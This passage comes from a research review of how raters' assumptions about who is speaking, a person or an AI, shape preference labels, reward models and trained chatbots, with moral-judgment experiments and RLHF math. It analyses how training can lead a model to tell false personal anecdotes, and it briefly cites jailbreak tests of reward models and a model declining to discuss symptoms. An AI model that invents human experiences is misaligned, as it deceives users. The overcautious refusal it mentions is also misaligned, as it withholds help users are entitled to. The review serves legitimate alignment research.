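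Rao, Wu and Cai used this method to compare human and machine authors. According to Wu and Cai's review, participants read sentences containing errors and learned that either a person or a language model had produced them. When participants attributed the sentences to the model, errors of meaning caused a smaller N400 effect, and errors of grammar caused a larger P600 effect, a later signal that researchers associate with problems in sentence structure.

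One plausible explanation is that people expect a language model to talk nonsense now and then but not to make grammatical mistakes. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise treated typos and bad grammar as signs of a human author. So who people think is speaking can affect how they respond even to a sentence with no "I" in it. But brain responses don't measure preference, and a reader who is less surprised by a nonsensical reply from a machine may still give it a low rating.

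Wu and Cai argue that readers start with an idea of the speaker, which affects how they interpret the words, and then revise that idea as they read. If this holds for chatbots, a rater who starts the camping story with a program in mind might be picturing a person partway through. The studies they review mostly concern human speakers, and they consider it an open question how similar people's ideas of artificial speakers are to their ideas of human ones.

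They also report that stereotypes about speakers have less effect on people who score higher on the personality trait openness. Two raters given the same instructions and reply could therefore differ in how much the speaker matters to them, as well as in which speaker they imagine.

### Conversational rules for a machine

The conversational rules that Schwarz used to explain survey answers don't mention humans, and a chatbot's reply can follow them. A further conversational rule, that speakers should say only what they believe to be true, can lead people to judge the same words differently, because whether "I've never been up a mountain" is true depends on who says it.

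The right amount of information may depend on the speaker too. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often removed details that the user hadn't asked for, because "overexplaining" gave the impression of thought. Volunteering useful details is considerate when a person does it, but some participants evidently didn't want it from a machine. They may have cut more than they would have liked as users, though, because they had been told to make the text less human.

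Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, also propose that a system's output should differ from a person's wherever the difference in their nature and abilities is relevant, because people who treat a system as human may rely on it too much. Their argument draws on research in psychology and linguistics, but it concerns how machines ought to talk, not what readers prefer.

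Abercrombie and colleagues' main example resembles the hiking pair. A user asks, "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?" The original reply says that, as an AI language model, it has no physical form, but it understands that many people enjoy the sensation. This reply would satisfy most instructions that name an AI. Abercrombie and colleagues still find it too human because it uses the words "I" and "understand", so they offer a version that refers to language models in the third person and describes what the training data suggests.

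Reply B in the hiking pair also falls short by that standard. "I'm an AI, so I've never been up one" is honest, but it uses "I". Its follow-up question, "Which route did you take?", implies curiosity, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often removed such questions. A version that satisfied everyone who objects to human-like language would be accurate but rather dismal for someone who had just enjoyed a hike.

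Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study seem to have felt this tension. Some noticed that even answering the user is human-like, but they kept the answer because the reply would be useless without it. They were also less likely to flag a human-like character when the user had clearly asked the chatbot to play one. In those cases the user had already said who the speaker was, and participants judged the words with that in mind.

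## Do people hold machines to different moral standards?

People who reject a chatbot's claim to have a brother may be holding it to the same standard of honesty as anyone else, because the claim is false when a chatbot makes it. To test whether the standards differ, researchers describe an act that either a human or a machine could perform with the same consequences, and change only who performs it. People sometimes want a machine to act differently from a human, but the direction of the difference depends on the dilemma, and in the best-known dilemma there may be almost no difference.

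### What would count as a value fork

The philosopher Markus Kneer gives an example of a value fork in a talk abstract, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Seminar* (2025). People might want a human to obey certain moral rules (a deontological approach) but want an AI in the same situation to produce the greatest total benefit (a utilitarian one).

Kneer separates the philosophical question of whether machines ought to follow different values from the factual question of whether ordinary people think they should. Experiments can answer only the factual question, which is also the relevant one for preference labels, since raters apply the standards they actually hold.

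People who blame a robot more than a human don't necessarily think the two should act differently. Someone may think that both should have acted, yet be more forgiving of the human who didn't.

### A robot at the switch

Much of this research uses a story that the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues introduced in 2015. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If nobody intervenes, the train will hit a wall and kill all four. Someone at a switch can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Some participants read that a repairman is at the switch, and others read that it is an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". Scheutz and Malle explain that this design lets researchers pinpoint where people's expectations of humans and robots match and differ.

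The 316 participants in the 2015 experiments expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought a human was allowed to divert the train, but still blamed a human more for diverting it than for leaving it alone.

Later work gives stronger support for a difference in how much people blame humans and robots than for a difference in what people think each should do. According to Chen and Xie, Malle's group found in thirteen studies reported in 2025 that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas of this kind, but blame humans less than robots for inaction. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, describes a similar pattern in three studies of a military dilemma.

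Chen and Xie's summary of this research suggests that people feel some sympathy for a human in a terrible position and so blame that person less. Most readers can imagine being unable to pull the lever. But people can sympathize with someone who froze without believing that freezing was right, so the difference in blame is weak evidence that they hold machines to different moral standards.

### When people want more from a machine than the best total

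Dilemmas in which the victim is the means of saving the others, as when someone pushes a bystander in front of a train to stop it, provide better evidence than the mine train story, where the lone miner's death is a side effect. Chen and Xie report that Chu and Liu (2023) found that fewer people said a human should sacrifice the victim in such cases than said a robot should.

Research on scarce resources contradicts the popular idea that people want machines to be utilitarian, even though the previous result fits that idea. Kneer and Viehoff (2025), in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*, asked what an agent should do when there isn't enough of something for everyone. Chen and Xie report that people wanted an AI to choose fairness over the greatest total welfare more often than they wanted a human to. With a scarce drug, for instance, drawing lots might be the fair choice, while treating whoever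 would gain the most years of life might produce the greatest total welfare.

In both cases people judge machines and humans differently, but in opposite directions. Their moral expectations of machines may vary with the situation rather than follow a single code. A rater told to judge a reply "by the standards for an AI" would not know whether to favour total benefit or fairness.

In rescues, too, people may not want machines simply to save the most lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which the agent had no choice but to rescue someone. It reports that people judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim of an accident than for saving two people who were to blame for it.

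According to the same work, researchers have found the preference for utilitarian robots specifically when the alternative was to do nothing. In the mine train story, the utilitarian choice is also the only one that requires action. Participants who wanted the robot to divert the train may have cared about the number of deaths, or they may just have thought that a repair robot ought to do something. The extra blame for a robot's inaction is consistent with either explanation.

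### Making the engineers visible

A robot's decision also reflects the decisions of the people who built it, although the mine train story usually leaves them out. Chen and Xie distinguish three targets that developers could aim for when they try to give an AI human values:

- how a human should act in a situation;
- how an AI should act in the same situation;
- how a human designer should program an AI to act in it.

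Research on value forks had compared only humans and AIs acting in the situation itself. Chen and Xie thought people might judge designers more strictly, because designers have time to reflect, while a repairman at a switch has only seconds to decide.

In August 2025, the researchers gave the mine train story to 1,002 US adults, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity. About a quarter judged a repairman, and another quarter judged the advanced robot. A third group judged the same robot but also read that the company's engineers had programmed it. The last group read this version too, but judged the engineers for programming the robot to divert the train. Participants said whether the action was morally permissible and whether the agent should do it, then explained their answers in a sentence or two. The researchers used a language model to help classify the explanations.

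| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it | Utilitarian explanations | Killing is worse than letting die | Robots shouldn't make such decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% | 67.6% | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% | 72.7% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Robot, with engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% | 65.1% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% | 60.6% | 12.0% | 5.6% |

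Participants were equally likely to say that the repairman and the robot were permitted to divert the train. Somewhat more of them said that the robot should divert it than said the repairman should, but that difference could be due to chance. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot, even though the robot, the lever and the deaths were the same.

| Comparison | Difference on "permissible" | Difference on "should" |
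|---|---|---|
| Robot compared with repairman | −0.1 (p = 0.988) | +5.6 (p = 0.143) |
| Programmed robot compared with robot | −9.2 (p = 0.029) | −10.4 (p = 0.008) |
| Engineers compared with robot | −8.1 (p = 0.053) | −13.4 (p = 0.001) |
| Programmed robot compared with repairman | −9.3 (p = 0.027) | −4.8 (p = 0.233) |
| Engineers compared with repairman | −8.2 (p = 0.050) | −7.8 (p = 0.058) |

Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter, more rule-based standards when they can see the human design behind a machine. The evidence is moderate. The four groups did differ overall on both questions (p = 0.034 for permissibility and p = 0.006 for "should"), and the researchers registered these tests before collecting data. But a strict correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005, and only the 13.4-point gap between the engineers and the robot would meet that threshold.

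The evidence that people judge engineers more strictly than a human at the switch is weaker still, since both comparisons are borderline. Most people in every group also approved of diverting the train, so the shift to rule-based thinking affected only a minority.

Chen and Xie propose two reasons why the engineers might matter. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a rule that the robot will apply every time. Or they may object to letting a machine make this kind of decision at all. The explanations provide some support for the second reason, because the view that robots shouldn't make such decisions was most common among people who judged the programmed robot. Someone could also hold both objections, distrusting a machine with the decision because it will follow a rule.

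### Why do only some studies find a fork?

With about 250 people per group, the true difference in permissibility between the repairman and the robot could plausibly be as large as 8 points in either direction, so the matching figures of 71.1% aren't strong evidence that people hold the two to the same standard. On "should", the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 2 points in the repairman's favour to about 13 in the robot's. The observed gap of 5.6 points is in the same direction as the 2015 result, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest difference of the kind Malle's group first reported.

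Much of the apparent conflict may therefore be about the size of the effect. The 2015 experiments were small, and such studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The thirteen later studies come from the same research group, which makes it more likely that the original difference in what people wanted was weak or unreliable, at least for this story.

The type of dilemma probably explains much of the rest. Kneer and Viehoff argue that a fork is unlikely in standard sacrificial dilemmas because most people already favour the utilitarian choice, whoever makes it. Their argument is only partly convincing, since 71% approval leaves plenty of room for a machine to score higher. But it fits the broader pattern, in which forks appear when the victim is the means of saving others or when fairness conflicts with total benefit.

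People may have become used to AI between 2015 and 2025, but this can't have removed forks altogether, because Kneer and Viehoff reported one in 2025. Chen and Xie also found no sign that people who knew more about AI, used it more often or had formal training in it responded differently to the four versions. This makes familiarity a less plausible explanation, though comparing people in a single year can't show how a decade of change affected everyone.

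The results also depend on which question participants are asked. Of Chen and Xie's participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway. They may have felt that both options were wrong but one was still necessary. A study that asks only about permissibility could therefore miss a difference in what people think humans and machines should do. A study of blame could find a difference even if people's answers to both of those questions are the same for humans and machines.

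People may also have pictured different machines. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo find that people judge a machine more like a human when they see it as having more agency, the ability to plan and act. An "advanced state-of-the-art" robot may seem like an agent, which could explain why people judged it much as they judged the repairman. Mentioning its engineers could make it seem more like a tool. Perceived agency can't fully explain Chen and Xie's results, because the engineers are human and people judged their decision about as strictly as the programmed robot's.

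Hidalgo (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. He found that people were more forgiving of humans in accidents but slightly harsher on humans in cases involving fairness, so it is too simple to say that people hold machines to higher standards. The fairness result is compatible with the finding that people want AIs to be fairer, because judging an unfair act afterwards is different from saying what an agent should choose.

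### Moral advice from an AI

A chatbot usually gives advice and leaves the user to act. Some philosophers have hoped that an artificial advisor could be more consistent and less biased than a human, but its influence also depends on whether people take its judgments seriously.

McElfresh, Conitzer and colleagues studied this with decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants answered 14 questions, received an assessment of their own morality that the researchers had assigned at random, and then chose between potential recipients in 20 pairs. Participants told by an "AI" that they would care more about life expectancy favoured patients with higher life expectancy. The assessments had a stronger effect when they seemed to come from expert psychologists.

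This result suggests that people can adopt a moral priority from an AI even when the assessment behind it is fake. It is less clear that they were following advice, because the assessment was presented as a description of their own values. They may have been trying to live up to it, or they may have had no firm view about life expectancy and accepted the suggestion that they did. Because the human source was a group of experts, the experiment can't show whether an ordinary person would have had more influence than the AI.

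The experiment concerns how much weight people give to a machine's moral assessment, whereas a value fork concerns what people think the machine should do. A person might ignore an AI's advice to divert the train and still believe that a robot at the switch should divert it.

Some people would rather machines not make moral decisions at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this aversion across nine studies, which included driving, legal, medical and military decisions. They attribute it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. A chatbot that helps a user think through a choice might avoid the objection, because the user still decides. A rater with this aversion might prefer a reply that sets out the considerations to one that gives a verdict.

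### From a switch to a sentence

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two chatbot replies, so applying them to preference labels is partly guesswork. The closest cases are probably those where the model itself makes a decision that affects people. Suppose a charity asks a model to divide $10,000 between two villages. One reply splits the money equally, and the other gives most of it to the village where it would prevent more illness. If Kneer and Viehoff's result applies to these labels, a rater who pictures an AI should choose the equal split more often than one who pictures a human official.

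Neither reply makes a false claim about the speaker, so Anthropic's and DeepMind's rules against pretending to be human would not determine which one a rater should prefer. A rater could follow those rules perfectly and still apply a human official's standards to the money.

The prediction is weaker if the charity's director asks only for advice. The director will make the decision, so a rater might reasonably judge both replies by what a human director should do, even knowing that an AI wrote them. In the mine train story, people usually judge the agent who pulls the lever. In a chat, the AI advises and a person acts, so experiments with robots at switches can't show whose standards a rater will use.

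The difference in blame could affect how raters judge cautious replies. If a user describes worrying symptoms and the model declines to discuss them, a rater who pictures a nervous employee may be sympathetic, while one who pictures a machine may see only a failure to help. Hidalgo's distinction suggests that a rater who imagines a well-meaning person might also penalize a kind reply with a harmful error less than a rater who looks only at the likely outcome. Both predictions are plausible, but people assign blame for things that have already happened, and raters may set it aside when they decide which reply should come next.

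Chen and Xie's experiment bears more directly on how to word instructions. Their three targets correspond to three questions that raters could be given, and people may answer them differently: "Which reply would be better from a person?", "Which reply would be better from an AI?" and "Which reply should we train our AI to give?" The last question draws attention to the developers and to the choice's effect on future replies. A rater who reads it is in much the same position as a participant judging the engineers, and might hesitate to turn an answer that suits one unusual case into a general habit.

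This parallel has limits. Chen and Xie didn't say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people may hold engineers less responsible for behaviour a system has learned. The change was also too small to reverse the majority's view in any group. If developers had combined the answers by majority vote, all four versions would have produced the same label.

Judging one kind of agent may also affect later judgments of another. After the mine train story, Chen and Xie's participants rated how important several moral concerns were for judging humans and for judging AI. One concern was purity, which involves sacredness and human dignity. Participants who had judged the repairman rated purity 1.85 points more important for AI than for humans, compared with 1.33 points among those who had judged the robot without its engineers (p = 0.002).

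The extra points may not reflect a real difference in standards, because the questionnaire worded the item about AI differently from the item about humans. But every group saw the same wording, so it can't explain why the groups differed. The analysis was exploratory and used ratings of abstract principles, but it suggests that a rater who spends the morning judging human customer service agents may apply a different standard to a chatbot's replies in the afternoon.

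## How does an unstated speaker pass into a reward model?

A reward model gets no record of the speaker a rater had in mind, so the imagined speaker can affect the model only through the rater's choice. If most raters picture a person, the reward model learns to score a false personal anecdote above an honest reply. Later training can then make a language model give the anecdote almost every time, even if the majority was modest. The hiking example illustrates this with made-up numbers, so it can't show how often it happens.

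### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from head-to-head contests. It assumes that every reply has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.5 gives about 82%, and a gap of −1.5 gives about 18%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would not change the probabilities.

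Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, even when raters don't choose in the way the formula assumes, training recovers the observed choice rates if any set of scores could produce them, and otherwise finds the closest fit. With only two replies, some gap between their scores always fits the observed rate exactly. The reward model therefore reproduces the rate at which raters chose the camping story, whatever their reasons.

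### Adding a speaker that nobody recorded

Suppose that a share q of raters imagine a human and the rest imagine an AI. Let d_H be the camping story's advantage over the "I'm an AI" reply when the speaker is a human, and d_AI its advantage when the speaker is an AI. The share of raters who choose the story is then

rate = q·σ(d_H) + (1 − q)·σ(d_AI)

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of formula for groups of people with different tastes. In the case discussed here, the two groups could have identical tastes and differ only in whom they picture as the speaker.

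Let d_H be 1.5, d_AI be −1.5 and q be 0.7. Raters who imagine a human choose the false anecdote over the honest reply 81.8% of the time, and those who imagine an AI choose it 18.2% of the time. Overall, raters choose the anecdote in 0.7 × 81.8% + 0.3 × 18.2% = 62.7% of comparisons. To reproduce that rate, the reward model scores the anecdote ln(0.627 / 0.373) = 0.52 higher than the honest reply.

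The reward model has learned a mild preference for the story, which none of the raters holds. Each rater sees a gap of 1.5 in one direction or the other. If every rater had imagined an AI, the model would have learned a gap of −1.5.

### How a small advantage becomes a habit

When developers train the language model towards higher scores, they usually keep it from drifting too far by subtracting a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a derivation of the best possible result under this arrangement:

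new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would tell the camping story 62.7% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. But developers often use much smaller values, such as the 0.02 OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Even with β = 0.1, the learned gap of 0.52 would multiply the odds by exp(5.2), or about 180, and the model would pick the story over 99% of the time.

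| Raters who imagine a human | Raters who choose the story | Learned advantage | How often the trained model picks the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.2% | −1.50 | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 37.3% | −0.52 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 55% | 53.2% | 0.13 | 78% |
| 70% | 62.7% | 0.52 | 99.4% |
| 100% | 81.8% | 1.50 | Over 99.9% |

The change around the middle is abrupt. At 55%, a developer reading the labels would see raters almost evenly divided, but the trained model would strongly favour the story.

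These figures describe the best policy for the given scores, which a real training run may not reach. They also assume that the model is initially equally likely to give either reply. If it initially told the story 1% of the time, the same gap in scores would raise that to about 65%, and if it told it 0.1% of the time, to about 15%. A model that has already learned to avoid inventing a family is therefore partly protected, but less so against a strong preference.

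Methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, have the same problem. They generally use the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and Shirali and colleagues show that they combine conflicting preferences in much the same way.

### Why the labels don't reveal the cause

A developer who sees that 62.7% of raters chose the camping story can't tell whether the raters were imagining different speakers, because at least three quite different situations would produce that rate.

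| What raters imagine | Story's advantage from a human | Story's advantage from an AI | Observed rate | Rate if the instructions named an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a human, 30% an AI | 1.5 | −1.5 | 62.7% | 18.2% |
| All a human | 0.52 | Unknown | 62.7% | Unknown |
| All an AI | Any value | 0.52 | 62.7% | 62.7% |

In the first situation, naming the speaker would reverse the result. In the third, it would change nothing, because raters already know that an AI is speaking and mildly prefer the story anyway. Collecting more labels under the same instruction would measure the 62.7% more precisely but would not separate these cases, because the equation has three unknowns (q, d_H and d_AI) and the labels give only one number.

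*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. When anonymous choices split evenly between two replies, every rater may be wavering, half may firmly favour one reply and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the form made them choose. No test based only on those choices can reliably distinguish these three cases.

Asking the same rater twice can distinguish the first row of the table from the other two. In the first row, two different raters would disagree 46.8% of the time, but one rater judging the pair twice would contradict themselves only 29.8% of the time. In the other two rows, both figures would be 46.8%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures the lasting differences between raters. They also recommend letting raters abstain, which reveals how many have no preference.

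Neither method identifies the speaker as the cause. A lasting split between raters could come from some liking anecdotes more than others do. And if raters picture a person on one occasion and a program on the next, the effect of the imagined speaker will look like random noise in a repeat test.

Comparisons among more than two replies can also show that raters are applying different standards, because their results may not fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose a third reply, "A clear day up there is hard to beat. Which route did you take?", has an advantage of 1 over the "I'm an AI" reply, whoever is speaking. A single set of scores that matched the first two comparisons would predict that the camping story beats this new reply 38.2% of the time. With the mixture of raters above, the story would win 45.8% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that one Bradley-Terry model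 can't generally represent a mixture of several.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that if each rater supplies limited data, pairwise choices aren't enough to identify hidden types of rater, even with unlimited raters. Rankings of three or more replies are enough. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four replies at a time, so their rankings may have held useful information that splitting the rankings into pairs obscured. Even then, a statistical method would only show that there were two types of rater, and someone would still have to work out what distinguished them.

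The direct way to find q is to change the instructions. If one group judges the pair as coming from a human and another judges it as coming from an AI, their rates supply σ(d_H) and σ(d_AI). Comparing these with the rate under the unnamed-speaker instruction gives

q = (62.7 − 18.2) / (81.8 − 18.2) = 0.70

This works only if naming the speaker changes whom raters imagine and nothing else, such as what they think the labels are for.

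### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's identity, a passing mood, or the goal a rater was told to pursue. An imagined speaker fits this definition. Siththaranjan et al. also note that raters who interpret the labelling instructions differently may be judging by different objectives without anyone recording it.

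Their main result is that standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating another reply across all the hidden contexts. Of the three replies to the hiker, the new reply beats the other two 63.6% of the time on average, the camping story 54.3% and "I'm an AI" 32.1%. The reward model would score them in that order, even though a rater who imagines an AI puts the camping story last.

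The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score, and an equal chance of comparison for every pair of replies. The last assumption matters because a reply's Borda count depends on which other replies it is compared with. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups favour different replies, and raising a third reply's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the two ranks higher. When they estimated preferences from 1,519 survey questions, changing the mix of options could alter the Borda ranking for about 20% of the questions. In those cases, a reply can rise or fall in the ranking for reasons unrelated to its quality or its speaker.

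If labels are votes, the instructions are part of what *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls "ballot design", along with the comparison format and the choice of outputs to show.

Borda count can also favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues describe one group that strongly wants long summaries, another that strongly wants short ones, and a third that slightly prefers medium ones. Standard training picks medium, although it has the lowest average score. For the hiker, a compromise might be quite good, since the third reply is friendly and makes no false claim about a brother. But training can favour such a reply only if the model sometimes produces one.

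Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, the Borda order matches the order of average scores if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply independently. Mood might come close to meeting this condition. An imagined speaker doesn't meet it, because it greatly affects the score of a claim about a brother but barely affects the score of a correct line of code.

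Even the average would be a strange target here, because the product's speaker is an AI, although 70% of raters picture a human. If the aim is to learn what people want from an AI, only d_AI is relevant. Giving each group some weight is a reasonable way to treat people fairly when their values differ, but the groups here are defined by which speaker they picture. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction when they argue that developers should represent genuine differences in values, but fix the question when people read it differently.

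### Losing the strength of a preference

The labels also don't record how strongly a rater prefers one reply. Suppose that 60% of raters imagine a person and find the camping story slightly better, by 0.5. The other 40% imagine an AI and find the story worse by 5, because they consider it a serious deception. If everyone always chooses the reply they prefer, the story wins 60% to 40%, even though its average value to raters, relative to the other reply, is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.7. The reward model would learn to score the story 0.41 higher than the other reply. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would then tell the story about 98% of the time.

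Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. These users outvote the students to whom the information matters a great deal.

The result in the camping example assumes that raters always choose the response they prefer. If they chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula instead, those who slightly preferred the story would pick it only 62% of the time, while those with a strong objection would almost never pick it. The story would win 37.6% of comparisons, and the reward model would learn an advantage of −0.51. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how strongly raters feel, though −0.51 is still much closer to zero than −1.7.

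Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that this information is reliable. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, which can't show how often people would choose each reply. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such choices can always find the model a developer would prefer overall.

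They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better reply. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took about 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained only on the choices, so the amounts weren't just noise. But the comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict.

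Recording strength would help with the deception example, because the average would correctly come out at −1.7. But it wouldn't show which raters were imagining an AI. The true figure for those raters is −5, and the average would still combine their ratings with those of people who imagined a human.

### When the missing context is the instruction

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the closest test with real labels, using Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. For half of the pairs, raters judged which reply was more helpful and honest, and for the other half, they judged which was more harmless. A reward model trained on all the pairs doesn't receive the instruction used for each one.

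The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. So the instruction behind the labels clearly affected the scores, and mixing two instructions produced a model that followed neither consistently. The study didn't include a reward model that was given the instruction for each pair, so it can't show how much of the 25.1% was due to omitting the instruction.

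Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. In one version, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the two combined. A developer could take a drop like this as a sign that something relevant is missing. The method overcomes the limits of a single pair by comparing each reply with many others and assuming a particular shape for the range of scores. It would probably predict a wide range for the camping story, but that range couldn't show whether raters disagreed about the speaker or about anecdotes.

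### What would block the effect

If raters prefer one reply by the same amount whoever is speaking, q drops out of the equation and leaving the speaker unstated does no harm. If the speaker changes only how strongly raters prefer that reply, it still ranks higher.

Informative prompts, such as those that gave InstructGPT a character to play, can establish who is speaking before anyone rates a reply, and the reward model receives the same prompts as input. Even without such a prompt, q may vary with the subject. Raters might picture a program when they check code and a person when they read small talk, so the reward model would learn to favour human claims mainly in small talk.

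Explicit rules work by lowering q or by making the required choice clear. With the numbers used here, the rules wouldn't have to reach every rater. If they reduced the share of raters who imagine a human from 70% to 30%, the learned advantage would become −0.52 and the trained model would almost never tell the story. A large enough penalty for breaking a rule, as in Sparrow's reward, could also make the story this rare.

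Another option is to give the reward model the context that raters had. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, warn that training can otherwise build raters' unstated assumptions into a model. They used GPT-4 to create pairs of replies where the better reply depended on a short description of what mattered. In one pair, one essay on pineapple pizza discussed nutrition and history, and the other discussed economics. Their reward model did no better than chance without the description, at 51%. A version trained on similar examples and given the description chose correctly 98.5% of the time.

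Those pairs were deliberately easy, and reward models from that period often failed to follow instructions. Before the extra training, the reward model still matched people's ordinary preferences in 65% of conversations from a public chatbot comparison site when it was instructed to rate poor replies higher. After the training, the figure fell to 52%, which is better but still far from the intended reversal.

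Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a reward model that reads a written principle before scoring replies. They found that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles. Their 200 principles cover content, structure, tone, logic and style, with no category for who is speaking. PrincipleBench, a test in *RLBFF* (2025), uses criteria such as missing information, repetition and awkward phrasing. Good results on either set of criteria would be only indirect evidence that a reward model can apply the norms for a particular speaker.

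Adding the annotation instruction to a reward model's input would supply no new information if every label came from the same question, such as "Which reply is better?" For the instruction to help, the developer would need labels collected under different named speakers, or a model that already understood what naming a speaker implies. For older data, the original wording may be unavailable, since Yu and colleagues note that many public datasets don't document the criteria their raters used.

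## What do preference datasets and trained models show?

Several patterns in preference datasets could result from how annotators imagined the speaker, but each has other plausible causes because the datasets differ in much more than the imagined speaker. There is stronger evidence that changing a labelling task, or the labels themselves, changes the models trained on those labels.

### Five layouts for the same task

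*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested how changing the screen layout of a labelling task affects the models trained on the labels. The researchers recruited 917 Americans to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but each person was randomly assigned to one of five layouts. Each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets.

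| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

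People applied each label least often when both questions were on the same screen, perhaps because some ticked one box and moved on. Question order mattered less than in an earlier study that Kern and colleagues describe, where people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the new data, the gap was in the same direction but less than 2 percentage points.

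The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the models from the four layouts that separated the questions made very similar predictions, with agreement of 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The one-screen layout, which had most affected people's labels for offensive language, produced a model that agreed less with the other four, at 0.68 to 0.75. No layout stood out in this way for hate speech.

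The models did not each do best on test labels from their own layout. They should have if each had learned the standard that its layout encouraged. Each layout also had only one group of raters, so it's unclear how much two models would differ just because different people supplied the labels.

The experiment is good evidence that the design of a labelling task can affect a trained model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of naming a speaker, because all five groups answered the same two questions and BERT was learning to sort tweets into categories, not to score replies.

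### Working backwards from the choices

Most preference datasets come from a single version of a task, so researchers have to infer from raters' choices what they were looking for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps.

1. They use a language model to convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair.
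2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the replies differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if these judgments don't match its values.
3. They estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices with the formula

P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers estimate α, β and γ from the data. They include ℓ because raters often prefer longer replies. They report each result as a change in win rate, which is how much more often a reply should win when it has more of the feature than its rival and both are the same length.

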